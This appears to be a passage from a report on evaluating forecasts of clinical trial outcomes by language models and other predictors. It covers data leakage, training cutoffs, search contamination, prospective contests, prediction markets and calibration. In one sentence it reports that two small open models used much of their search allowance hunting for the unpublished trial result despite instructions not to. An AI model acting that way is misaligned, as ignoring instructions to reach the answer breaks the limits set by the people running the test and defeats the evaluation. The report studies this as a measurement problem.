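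XGBoost's decline came from the enrolment leak. Sponsors typically post results about a year after a trial ends, so a trial that started after 2015 and posted in 2025 or later had usually run for a long time, even if it stopped early. The stopped trials in the newest group had lasted a median of 38 months and enrolled 358 patients, compared with 22 months and 63 patients in the oldest group. Low enrolment strongly indicated that a trial had stopped in the oldest group, but in the newest group stopped trials had more patients than completed ones, and enrolment alone had an AUC of 0.490. XGBoost had lost its main predictor, so its decline doesn't show whether the trials had become harder to predict.

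Checks based on dates have a more general weakness. According to *Test of Time* (2025), whether performance drops after a training cutoff depends strongly on how researchers word the questions, even when the source material is the same. A drop may therefore be due to the wording, and a model whose performance does not drop may still have seen the answers.

### Trials that ended after the cutoff

The most direct solution is to test models on outcomes that occurred after their training data ended. Fezzi found 136 further cancer trials whose registry status first changed to completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's stated cutoff. The models received the last version of each record before that change, with enrolment removed.

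Every language model did much worse than it had on the main set. Claude's AUC was 0.722 (95% confidence interval 0.636 to 0.804) and GPT-5.5's was 0.647 (0.546 to 0.743), both better than guessing. Gemini, at 0.590, and DeepSeek, at 0.574, may not have done better than guessing. XGBoost scored 0.566. Claude's lead over XGBoost was large, but its confidence interval just included zero.

Only GPT-5.5 had a stated cutoff before all these outcomes. Gemini's was March 2026, and DeepSeek had not published one. For Claude, the clean trials were the 43 that ended on or after 1 July 2026. Its AUC on them was 0.824, while the other models scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

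Claude's result looks excellent but is imprecise, because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped. Each stopped trial accounts for a ninth of the AUC, so moving one from the bottom of Claude's ranking to the top would lower the AUC by 0.11. A forecaster who guessed would score below 0.29 or above 0.71 about one time in twenty. Claude probably had some skill on these trials, but too few had stopped to tell whether its true AUC was closer to 0.70 or 0.90.

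The reasons the nine trials stopped also had little to do with whether the drugs worked. One sponsor cited an interim analysis, and the others cited business decisions, funding, enrolment or drug supply. As in the main set, the label is whether a trial was completed, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could predict which trials would meet their primary endpoints.

It is also unclear how much of the drop in performance from the main set to the later trials was due to the loss of memorised outcomes. The later trials were still open in late 2025 and did not need to have posted results, so they may have been harder to forecast. XGBoost's AUC without enrolment was about the same on both sets, but this is weak evidence that they were equally difficult, because XGBoost had so little skill on the main set that its AUC could hardly have fallen. Li and colleagues could use human forecasts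 to check how difficult their questions were, but no similar record exists for these trials.

Some outcomes may also have been knowable earlier than the registry suggests, because its status field can lag by years. Fezzi therefore repeated the analysis on 83 trials whose primary data collection ended after the cutoff or no more than six months before it. The models ranked in the same order.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

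Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's stated knowledge cutoff is a guideline, because developers publish it to tell users when the model's knowledge may be out of date. It may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages can add newer information. When they told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was November 2023, a month after the official date, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This example is not conclusive, because in October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in November, and the model could have guessed the date.

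Their safer rule is to use the model's release date as the cutoff, because a fixed model has no access to later information unless someone adds it to the prompt or gives the model a search tool. The version of GPT-5.5 that Fezzi tested is dated 23 April 2026. Under this rule, trials that ended between December and late April would no longer count as certainly unseen, which would leave fewer than 136 trials in the clean set.

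A model's stated cutoff can also be later than the point where its knowledge ends. According to Google's documentation, Gemini 3.6 Flash's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025, more than a year before its stated cutoff. A trial that ended before a model's stated cutoff therefore may or may not be in its training data.

### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Fezzi used the differences between the models' training cutoffs to separate the effect of remembered outcomes from the effect of trial difficulty. The outcome of a trial that ended in February 2026 could be in Claude's training data but not in GPT-5.5's. If remembered outcomes explain why Claude is better, its lead should be larger on trials like this one than on trials that ended after both cutoffs. Both models forecast the same trials, so a harder set should not by itself favour either of them.

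| Comparison | Trials only the first model could have seen | Its lead in AUC on those trials | Its lead on the 43 latest trials | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.5 | 93 | 0.010 | 0.237 | −0.227 (−0.447 to −0.042) |
| Claude and Gemini | 43 | 0.074 | 0.302 | −0.228 (−0.468 to 0.013) |
| Gemini and GPT-5.5 | 50 | −0.122 | −0.065 | −0.057 (−0.254 to 0.154) |

If Claude were remembering outcomes, the differences should be positive, but all three are negative. They are not independent, because every comparison uses the same 43 latest trials, nine of which were stopped. If Claude was lucky on those trials, the first two rows are misleading.

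The figure of 0.010 is more informative because it does not depend on the latest trials. On the 93 trials that only Claude could have seen, Claude was barely ahead of GPT-5.5, and the upper end of the interval for its lead was 0.092, so recent outcomes in its training data probably gave it no large advantage. This is little evidence about older trials, which both models could have seen and often identified by number.

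The same kind of comparison can detect memory of outcomes. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with an earlier cutoff, had 0.204. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse. The difference from Fezzi's result may be due to publicity, since few people write about a registry entry changing to "terminated". When Li and colleagues told the models to ignore later knowledge, the largest remaining gap was on geopolitical questions, which newspapers cover heavily, and there was almost no gap on business questions.

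Wang and colleagues' results show why it is useful to test a second model. Claude Opus 4.5 could have seen the answers to their Winter 2025 questions but not to their Summer 2025 questions. Its balanced accuracy on questions about meeting an endpoint fell from 80% in winter to 58% in summer. Wang and colleagues treat its uneven performance as a sign that training data may have helped. But GPT-5, which had an earlier cutoff, fell from 78% to 58% on the same questions, so most of Claude's fall must have another cause, probably that the summer questions were harder.

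Contamination can still change which models appear to be best. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gave 15 language models questions from the prediction market Manifold. On the initial 208 questions, the average forecast of the ten large commercial models had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.345 for five small models that can run on a personal computer. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the scores were 0.312 and 0.340, so the small models' score was only 9% worse, down from 36%.

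Individual rankings also changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.53. Some of this change is chance, because 94 questions are too few to rank 15 models precisely. But the large models generally had later cutoffs, and a later cutoff raises a model's score on old questions even if the model is no better at forecasting. The same could happen on a leaderboard built from old trials.

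### Search results that carry later knowledge

Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer. In a back-test, researchers usually limit the search engine to pages from before the supposed date of the forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions.

| At least one page contained | Google | DuckDuckGo |
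|---|---|---|
| Major information from after the date | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |
| The answer itself | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |

A page can keep its original date while its contents change. For a question about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a 2017 page whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. An old article may also sit beside links to current news, and some pages display the wrong date. Missing information can also be a clue. If a timeline of a conflict runs to 2025 and mentions no war, there probably was none. Similarly, a drug's disappearance from a company's list of drugs in development could hint at the result of its trial.

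El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect of leaked answers by giving a language model different sets of pages for 93 questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that strongly suggested or stated the answer. Nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leak. They had chosen these 93 questions because the search had turned up the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

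Search results can hint at the answer even after pages that reveal it are removed, because search engines rank old pages using what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began. A search for treatments for a disease might favour the drug that later succeeded, even if every page dates from before its trial.

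Some developers of trial predictors avoid the open web. Liu and colleagues let their system search only medical articles and registry records, and admitted only articles published before the trial being predicted began. But they filtered registry records by the date each trial started, not the date its results were posted. A trial that began a month before the predicted one and reported three years later would pass this filter, and unless they removed the later fields, its record would include results that weren't available when the predicted trial began. They also gave the language model each trial's NCT identifier, which makes it easier for the model to recall the trial.

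### A checklist for back-tests on trials

| Route | Audit | Sign of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that change after the outcome | Compare each field as first registered with its current value, and use the change alone to rank the trials | The change predicts the outcome, as the enrolment ratio did |
| Choice of trials | Check that every possible outcome could be known by the date of the test | Recent trials are nearly all failures or early stops |
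| Related trials | Repeat the test with each drug programme entirely on one side of the split | The AUC falls |
| Training on results from the future | Remove training trials whose results were not public on the supposed forecast date | The AUC falls |
| Recognition of the trial | Give the model the design and ask for the exact identifier | It returns the right number |
| Recall of the outcome | Give the model only the identifier and title | It does about as well as with the full design |
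| Knowledge beyond the stated cutoff | Score separately the trials whose first results appeared after the model's release | Performance is worse on these trials than on equally hard older ones |
| Differences in difficulty that look like recall | Compare models with different cutoffs, or people, on the same trials | A model's lead is larger where only that model could have seen the outcome |
| Web search | Use copies of pages saved before the outcome, and repeat the test without search | Search helps much more with live pages than with saved ones |

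## Forecasts made before the results are public

In a prospective test, forecasters record their probabilities while a trial's results are unpublished, and the tester scores them once the results come out. A model cannot recall an outcome that nobody has announced, and no registry field can reveal it. Showing that the results were unpublished when the forecasts were made is harder than it sounds, and the tester has to wait for the results before scoring.

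### How a round of CT Open works

Wang and colleagues begin each quarterly round of CT Open, the trial prediction contest described earlier, by releasing questions about randomised drug trials that seem likely to report within a three-month window. A program writes the questions from each trial's registered arms and endpoints, so writing them doesn't require knowing the results. Participants usually have two to three months to submit forecasts and may use any method or source of information. The deadline is the day before the window opens, which was 31 May for the first live round, Summer Open 2026.

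When the window closes, the organisers work out which trials they can score. A trial qualifies if it had no public results before the window and usable results during it. An automated search checks this in four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both with web search, look for any report of the trial's results from before the window. If either finds one, the trial is out.
2. The same models look for later results. If neither finds any, the trial is out.
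3. A separate search engine looks for earlier results by the trial's title, by its NCT identifier and with a query that GPT-5 writes. The program also searches four collections of journal articles and preprints. It then works out when each page appeared, taking the earliest date if there are several.
4. GPT-5 reads each early page twice, first to decide whether it concerns the same trial and then whether it reports results. If a page passes both checks, the trial is out.

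Even a blog post or financial filing that hints at how well the drug is working counts as results and excludes the trial. News stories often omit the NCT identifier, so GPT-5 also compares the drugs, sponsors, locations and patient numbers.

GPT-5.4 then compares the published results with the questions and discards any question the results don't answer. For example, if a company announces that 45% of patients improved on the drug and 38% on placebo, but doesn't report whether the difference was statistically significant, the question is not scored.

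Wang and colleagues tested the search on 50 randomly chosen trials. A researcher spent two to four hours on each one and read more than 200 web pages. The researcher found no earlier results for 49 of the trials. For the other, the researcher found a 2024 LinkedIn post in which the lead investigator had shared a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results. Wang and colleagues called this trial ambiguous and removed it. They also searched Embase, a subscription database that includes conference abstracts, for every trial in their two test sets and found no earlier results.

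They conclude that the search is at least 98% accurate, but 98% is only the rate in their sample. With one doubtful case in 50, the true rate of missed results could be as high as 11%. Missed results would not necessarily help a forecaster, though, because an AI agent searching the same web would probably miss most of them too. The expert check described earlier also supported 99 out of 100 answers.

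The scoring is less suited to a test of calibration. Wang and colleagues ask the language models for a probability for each possible answer, but their published scores use only the most probable answer. They report balanced accuracy and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the different answers, but no Brier scores.

### Two test sets built afterwards

The first live leaderboard was due on 7 September 2026 and the second in the first week of December. The paper predates both, and its results come from two question sets, Winter 2025 and Summer 2025. Wang and colleagues built these retrospectively by applying their search to trials with no public results before 31 January and 31 August 2025 respectively. They then ran the models on the questions.

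These careful back-tests use a search to remove trials that had reported before the cutoff, but a model may still have seen later results in training. An agent also needs a date filter on its web searches, which is unnecessary in a live round because the results are not yet public.

The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent. Guessing would score 50 on the endpoint and superiority questions and 33 on the comparative ones, which have three possible answers.

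| Forecaster | Endpoint, winter | Endpoint, summer | Superiority, winter | Superiority, summer | Comparative, winter | Comparative, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 72 | 66 | 64 | 62 | 79 | 46 |
| Neural network | 72 | 68 | 58 | 68 | 75 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 70 | 59 | 68 | 72 | 52 | 60 |
| o3-mini with similar trials | 73 | 59 | 69 | 73 | 57 | 61 |
| o3-mini as an agent | 67 | 63 | 68 | 74 | 56 | 93 |
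| GPT-5 | 78 | 58 | 71 | 74 | 55 | 64 |
| GPT-5 with similar trials | 78 | 56 | 72 | 74 | 57 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 | 58 | 69 | 74 | 55 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar trials | 82 | 63 | 70 | 74 | 55 | 50 |

The superiority results are the most reliable, because they come from 470 questions in winter and 662 in summer. The language models scored between 68% and 74% on these questions. GPT-5 beat the best of the simpler models by seven percentage points in winter but by less than one in summer, when logistic regression reached 73%. On the summer endpoint questions, the random forest and the neural network beat every language model in the table. HINT, the neural network from 2022, scored between 62% and 67% on the superiority and endpoint questions.

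Wang and colleagues tested what the simpler models relied on by shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much worse the forecasts became. Shuffling the endpoint description worsened the forecasts most, which suggests that the models had partly learned which endpoints trials tend to meet. Shuffling the number of patients lowered the random forest's macro-F1 by only 0.1 percentage points, so the enrolment leak that inflated scores in Fezzi's audit probably had little effect here.

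The comparative results are nearly useless for ranking the systems. In summer, 46 of the 49 questions had the answer "no significant difference", two favoured the treatment and one favoured the comparison arm. Balanced accuracy gives each of the three answers equal weight, so the one question that favoured the comparison arm was worth 33 points, the same as the o3-mini agent's lead over plain o3-mini. Wang and colleagues mark the agent's improvement in macro-F1 as statistically significant, but a category with one question provides little evidence, whatever statistical method is used. Always answering "no significant difference" would have been right 94% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 33%.

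### What retrieval and agents added

For the rows marked "with similar trials", a program found an average of about 15 completed trials similar to the one being forecast and gave the model their results. This is close to forecasting from a reference class, except that the model has to determine how much each past case matters. Wang and colleagues had also tried giving the models animal and observational studies, but this made the forecasts worse.

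Retrieving past trials helped a little in most cases. Among the large models, Claude improved most clearly, from 58% to 63% on the summer endpoint questions, while GPT-5 got slightly worse on the same questions. When retrieval led to a wrong forecast, the past trials were usually relevant, but the model had missed an important difference. For example, a small open model asked about a trial called MIRACLE retrieved a comparable trial called MARVEL, but did not account for the fact that MIRACLE enrolled the patients MARVEL had excluded.

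The agents could search the web and read pages for up to 25 rounds before answering. This cost more than $1,000 for o3-mini alone, so Wang and colleagues did not try it with GPT-5 or Claude. The o3-mini agent did slightly worse than plain o3-mini on the winter endpoint and superiority questions and slightly better on the summer ones. In one case it searched a website for patients with a rare disease and found a blog by someone who had taken part in a similar trial. Two small open models used much of their search allowance looking for the unpublished result, despite instructions not to.

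### Did Claude remember the winter answers?

Claude Opus 4.5 could have seen the winter answers in training, but GPT-5's accuracy on endpoint questions fell almost as much from winter to summer. Claude's fell three points more, but the winter set has only 14 endpoint questions with a negative answer, and each is worth 3.6 points of balanced accuracy. On the superiority questions, where the sample is much larger, Claude was two points behind GPT-5 in winter and level with it in summer. Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues list superiority accuracy among the measures on which Claude led in winter, but their table shows GPT-5 ahead, 71% to 69%.

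GPT-5 is not a perfect control either. OpenAI released it in August 2025, more than six months after the winter cutoff, so by the stricter release-date rule its training data could also have included some winter results. The best control is o3-mini, which came out in January 2025. Its accuracy on endpoint questions fell by 11 points, and the random forest's fell by five, so at least part of the decline seems to come from the questions. The mix of questions also changed, with primary endpoints making up 54% of all winter questions and 34% of all summer ones. The rest of the decline could be due to chance or to both large models having memorized some results.

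The two published measures also make it possible to estimate what kinds of mistake the models made on endpoint questions:

| Model and set | Endpoints met that it predicted | Endpoints missed that it predicted | How often it predicted success | How often endpoints were met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, winter | 44 of 66 | 12 of 14 | 58% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, winter | 49 of 66 | 12 of 14 | 64% | 83% |
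| GPT-5, summer | 52 of 109 | 25 of 37 | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, summer | 61 of 109 | 22 of 37 | 52% | 75% |

Both models gave probabilities of success that were far too low. In summer, GPT-5 gave less than an even chance to about half of the endpoints that were met. It was right on only 53% of the questions, while always predicting success would have been right on 75%. This may be partly because successes are more likely to be published, so a model that had learned the success rate of all trials would underestimate the rate in this set.

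Newer models need to be tested in the live rounds, because a high score on the 2025 sets would now be hard to interpret. The latest models in Fezzi's audit could return the exact identifier for 36% to 66% of the cancer trials with results posted since 2025.

### Insilico's advance predictions

Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, has published dated forecasts of trial outcomes since 2016. Its system, inClinico, estimates the chance that a drug in phase 2 will move on to phase 3. It combines separate scores for the trial's design, the patients enrolled and the drug's target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on). Borfitz (2023), in *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*, reports the company's account of how well inClinico works.

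Insilico most often quotes an AUC of 0.88. One passage of Borfitz's article attributes this figure to prospective validation, but the article's fuller description is of a back-test, in which Insilico trained the system on trials from 1995 to 2017 and tested it on results from 2018 to 2021. The AUC was about 0.72 for drugs that act in a new way. The target score alone reached 0.84 overall, so information about the trial's design and patients added little.

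Far fewer forecasts were made before the results were public. In 2022, Insilico published predictions for more than 40 ongoing phase 2 trials at small and mid-sized biotech companies. By August 2023, 14 of the trials had reported results, and the company counted 11 of its predictions (79%) as correct. *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy* (Buntz, 2023) quotes Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that the validation used 17 trials. No number of correct predictions out of 17 rounds to 79%, so Insilico probably scored only 14 of them.

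Eleven correct predictions out of 14 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 49% to 95%. Zhavoronkov told Buntz that around 60% of phase 2 trials fail. If so, someone who always predicted failure would have about a one in eight chance of getting at least 11 of 14 right. The company may also have been predicting the easier cases, since Zhavoronkov estimated that the system could predict only 20% to 25% of trials with meaningful accuracy.

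It is also unclear what counted as a success. Borfitz reports that Insilico judged the predictions by the companies' share prices. Zhavoronkov described three criteria: the significance of the results, the decision to go on to phase 3 and a brief rise in the share price. Share prices move when results differ from what investors expected, so a company's shares can fall even when its drug meets its endpoint. In BioTradingArena, a separate benchmark, forecasters predict these price reactions. A model could score well on it by correctly judging what investors expect, even with little information about the drug, so these scores should not be pooled with those for endpoint forecasts.

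Insilico also reported a 35% return over nine months on a portfolio of hypothetical option trades based on the forecasts. A few large price moves can produce a return like that, so it adds little to the count of 11 out of 14. The dated forecasts are more useful, because many of the other trials have probably reported results by now and an outsider could score all the forecasts for those trials with one definition of success fixed in advance.

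Insilico now tests other companies' models as well. *ClinBench Quarterly (Insilico)*, an entry in BioBenchmarks' catalogue of biology benchmarks, describes a set of 25 tasks on predicting trial outcomes that Insilico refreshes every three months. According to BioBenchmarks, the top entries on Insilico's leaderboards include versions of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini, but Insilico's own models do not appear there. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine began offering a wider benchmark as a service, with more than 300 evaluations across drug discovery and development. A developer gives Insilico access to a model, and Insilico scores its answers and issues a report.

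The test is prospective only if Insilico fixes the questions and collects the answers before the results are out. Refreshing the questions every quarter makes memorisation less likely but does not ensure this. For example, a question written in April about a trial that reported in February is a back-test for any model that can search the web.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 when a trial meets its endpoint and costs 60 cents, the price implies a chance of about 60%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. The price therefore acts as a public forecast that changes as people learn more.

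Endpoint Arena applies this to phase 2 trials. According to Fierce Biotech's *Betting on biotech*, it was still a pilot without real money, and its contracts covered trials by companies including argenx and Jazz Pharmaceuticals. An AI model sets the opening odds from public information, and users then trade. A tester should record the opening odds separately, because they are the AI's own forecast. The later price also reflects users' opinions, or stays at the opening odds if nobody trades.

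Kalshi, a large American prediction market, started a real-money pilot on 16 July 2026. Its partner, AppliedXL, uses AI to analyse public data. According to the law firm Steptoe, the pilot covers late-stage trials and FDA decisions, and Kalshi lists a contract only after the trial has finished enrolling patients. Each contract names the public document that will settle it, such as an FDA approval letter or the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. Before trading begins, AppliedXL defines how to interpret that document.

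Prediction market contracts avoid much of the confusion over what "success" means, but timing can still cause trouble. One contract asks whether the FDA will approve a multiple myeloma drug from Gilead by the end of 2026. Someone certain of eventual approval should still give less than 100%, because the decision could come in January 2027. If a contract depends on results posted to a registry, a press release may reveal the answer months before the sponsor posts them and the contract settles. By then the price will be close to 0 or 100 cents, and scoring it would count traders' knowledge of the result as forecasting skill. The fair price to score is the last one before the results are announced.

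| Source of forecasts | Outcomes scored so far | Scoring rule | Who determines the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT Open, live rounds | First leaderboard due September 2026 | Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 in the published tests | Language models, with an expert check of 100 answers |
| inClinico | 14 or 17 | Share of predictions correct | Insilico |
| ClinBench Quarterly | – | – | Insilico |
| Endpoint Arena | – | Profit or loss in play money | – |
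| Kalshi and AppliedXL | – | Profit or loss in real money | A public document, read by AppliedXL's criteria |

A dash means that the accounts named above do not include the information. Insilico's forecasts are the only ones in the table with a published count of results, which the company compiled itself. None of these sources has published a Brier score or a calibration curve.

### Too little money to make a good price

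A market price is a less reliable forecast when there is little trading. Fierce Biotech put the total staked on all of Kalshi's biotech contracts at less than $50,000, a figure that apparently predates the pilot.

Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and an expert believes the trial has a 60% chance of success. Spending $500 buys 1,250 contracts, with an expected profit of $250. That would hardly pay for a day spent studying the trial, and the expert might make less because, in a small market, the purchase drives up the price. The people best able to correct a bad price therefore have little financial reason to do so.

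Thin trading also makes it hard to say what the market's forecast is. If the highest offer to buy is 35 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 55 cents, any probability between 35% and 55% is a fair reading. If the trial succeeds, the squared error is 0.42 for a forecast of 35% and 0.20 for a forecast of 55%. That difference is much larger than the differences between good and bad forecasters in most of the studies above. An AI system that scores better than such a market may not have outperformed any actual forecaster.

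More money would bring in more careful traders, but also larger rewards for people who already know the answer.

### Inside information

Many people can learn something about a trial before the public does, including the sponsor's staff, its consultants and the committee that reviews the data during the trial, and some have traded on what they learned. Steptoe cites Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital, who was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2014 for trading on confidential results from an Alzheimer's drug trial. Prosecutors put the profits and avoided losses at about $275 million.

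Kalshi forbids trading on confidential information and checks that traders do not work for the companies involved in a trial. Martoma would have passed that check because he worked for a hedge fund. An outside consultant might pass too, such as the one the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged in January 2026 with buying shares while knowing of a trial's favourable results. Enforcement is also weak. Fierce Biotech cites an estimate that the authorities uncover only about 15% of insider trading in the United States, and notes that a smaller agency oversees prediction markets. EconoTimes' *Kalshi and Polymarket Add U.S. Measles Contracts as Health Markets Expand* shows that the pilot was still attracting scrutiny over confidential information in November 2026.

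Insider trading makes a prediction market look better at forecasting than it is. If someone who has seen the data pushes a price from 50 to 90 cents a week before a positive result is announced, the market scores very well, but its price reflects inside knowledge and not a forecast. An AI system that gave the trial a sensible 50% chance would score worse than the market, while one that copied the market price would score just as well. CT Open allows participants to use any source, including market prices. To measure a model's own forecasting ability, a tester would have to withhold those prices, or at least score the model with and without them.

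### When the odds change the trial

A forecast can affect a trial by influencing the people the trial depends on. Melinda Chu, a physician who has helped run trials, told Fierce Biotech that patients who see poor odds may decide not to join. She gave the example of a small company that needs 20 patients to secure its next round of funding and gets only 16.

Losing a fifth of the patients also reduces the trial's power. In the earlier example, power would fall from about 60% with 100 patients in each arm to about 50% with 80. If a price that was too low caused this loss, it would make the trial more likely to fail and the price itself more accurate. If the trial then failed, the records would show the pessimistic forecast and the failure, but not the forecast's effect on the trial.

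People who bet that a trial will fail would also have a reason to make it fail. Chu expects some of them to talk a drug down on social media. Allyn (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, reports researchers' warnings that betting could interfere with drug development. Kalshi and Polymarket reply that their markets give patients valuable information. Michael Fischer, who runs Endpoint Arena, similarly thinks patients deserve to know a trial's chance of success, and says that if poor results end a trial early, "that's a good thing".

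Fischer's argument works if the odds are accurate. A patient deciding whether to enrol could reasonably want a well-calibrated forecast, but a price set by an AI model and a handful of traders has not been shown to be one. Fischer also suggests that people already taking a drug for one disease could bet on its trial in another if they notice an improvement, which might add real information. It would be much more troubling if patients in a blinded trial, where nobody is supposed to know who is receiving the drug, did the same. They could guess their treatment from its side effects, and many endpoints depend on the symptoms patients report.

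Kalshi's rule of waiting until enrolment closes protects recruitment, but it does not stop patients from dropping out when they see the odds or protect against someone who can influence the measurements. A forecasting contest can avoid these problems by keeping every submission secret until the results are out.

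## Measuring calibration on trial forecasts

Recording forecasts before the results come out makes a test fair, but it doesn't measure how well calibrated the forecaster was. The Brier score alone is not enough to measure calibration, because it also depends on discrimination and on how often trials succeed.

### What goes into a Brier score

In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which are calculated by grouping forecasts that have the same stated probability. For each group, *f* is that probability and *o* is the share of its events that happened. *p* is the share of events that happened across all groups.

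| Part | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | *p*(1 − *p*) | How evenly the outcomes are split; the forecaster cannot change it |
| Reliability | Average of (*f* − *o*)² | Miscalibration; lower is better |
| Resolution | Average of (*o* − *p*)² | How much the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate; higher is better |

The averages give each forecast equal weight, so a group of 50 counts five times as much as a group of 10. The Brier score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution. Despite the name, a high reliability value means poor calibration. Forecasters use many probabilities, so testers usually group them into bins such as 70–80%, which makes the formula only approximate.

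An overconfident forecaster may have high resolution but poor reliability, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Foresight Arena*, a live contest for AI forecasters. Forecaster B in the opening example was like this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies the same split between resolution and reliability to language models' forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

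In Fezzi's audit of 675 cancer trials, 75.4% were completed, so the uncertainty is 0.754 × 0.246, or 0.185. A forecaster who gave every trial a 75.4% chance of completion would have only one group, in which *f*, *o* and *p* are all equal. Reliability and resolution would both be zero, so the Brier score would equal the uncertainty, 0.185.

Nobody could have known the 75.4% completion rate in advance, so the audit's baseline uses the 84.2% rate of the older trials in the training set. The baseline's reliability term is (0.842 − 0.754)², or 0.008, which raises its Brier score to 0.193.

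Raw Brier scores can mislead when comparing sets of trials with different success rates. A tester can instead use the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a constant forecast. It is 0% for a forecaster who does only as well as the constant forecast and 100% for a perfect one. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of new words, the Brier score rose from 0.067 in one experiment to 0.115 in another. Because the two experiments had different base rates, the rise exaggerated the decline in calibration and understated the loss of information.

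### Calibrated but uninformative

A forecaster who gives every trial a 75.4% chance is perfectly calibrated on the audit's trials, but these forecasts don't help anyone choose between two trials. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual Pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so this forecaster looks miscalibrated. But the better-informed forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099, because the gain in resolution (0.0019) is larger than the loss in reliability (0.0005).

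Forecasters can use past trials to get this kind of easy calibration in a more useful form. In the earlier comparison of baselines, forecasting each phase 3 programme at the approval rate for its disease area scored 0.220, compared with 0.242 for using the overall rate for every programme. The disease-area rates were calculated from the same programmes they were scored on, so reliability was zero and the whole improvement of 0.022 was resolution.

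A forecaster could also break the past rates down by phase, sponsor and use of biological markers, and would remain calibrated as long as those rates held. The long record of past trials makes them attractive for testing, but it also makes good calibration easy to achieve. A better test is how much resolution a forecaster adds to the best available table of past rates.

Fezzi knew of no trial-prediction study with a reliability curve, which plots observed frequencies against stated probabilities, but *SPOT* (2023) includes such curves for the SPOT model and its predecessor, HINT. SPOT's curves are generally closer to the diagonal, where frequencies match probabilities, especially in phases 2 and 3. Its forecasts also stay close to the average success rate for each trial's topic, while HINT's vary more widely, and this seems to have given SPOT some of its calibration. SPOT's AUC was slightly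 lower than HINT's in both phase 2 (0.630 against 0.645) and phase 3 (0.711 against 0.723).

HINT was badly overconfident in phase 1. Trials it gave roughly a 35% chance of success succeeded about 50% of the time, and those it gave roughly 70% succeeded only about 58% of the time. If half of all trials were in each group, the reliability term of the Brier score would be 0.018 and the resolution term only 0.002. The Brier score would be about 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

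*SPOT* also cites the model's higher PR-AUC as evidence that its probabilities are well calibrated. This is a mistake because PR-AUC, like AUC, depends only on the order of the forecasts.

### How well calibrated the audited models were

Fezzi measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), sorting forecasts into ten bins of equal width and taking the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

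The table covers forecasts made from the full registry record. The last two columns are estimates based on the effect of recalibration, explained below.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | ECE | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration | Reliability (estimate) | Resolution (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.096 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.006 | 0.062 |
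| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.083 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| XGBoost | 80.7% | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Always 84.2% | 84.2% | 0.087 | 0.193 | – | 0.008 | 0 |

Against a constant forecast of 75.4%, Claude's skill score was 46%, GPT-5.5's and Gemini's were both 30%, and DeepSeek's was −20%. Every Brier score was worse without the enrolment field, which leaked the outcome. Claude's rose to 0.113, GPT-5.5's to 0.142, Gemini's to 0.150 and DeepSeek's to 0.258. XGBoost's rose to 0.197, which was worse than the constant forecast.

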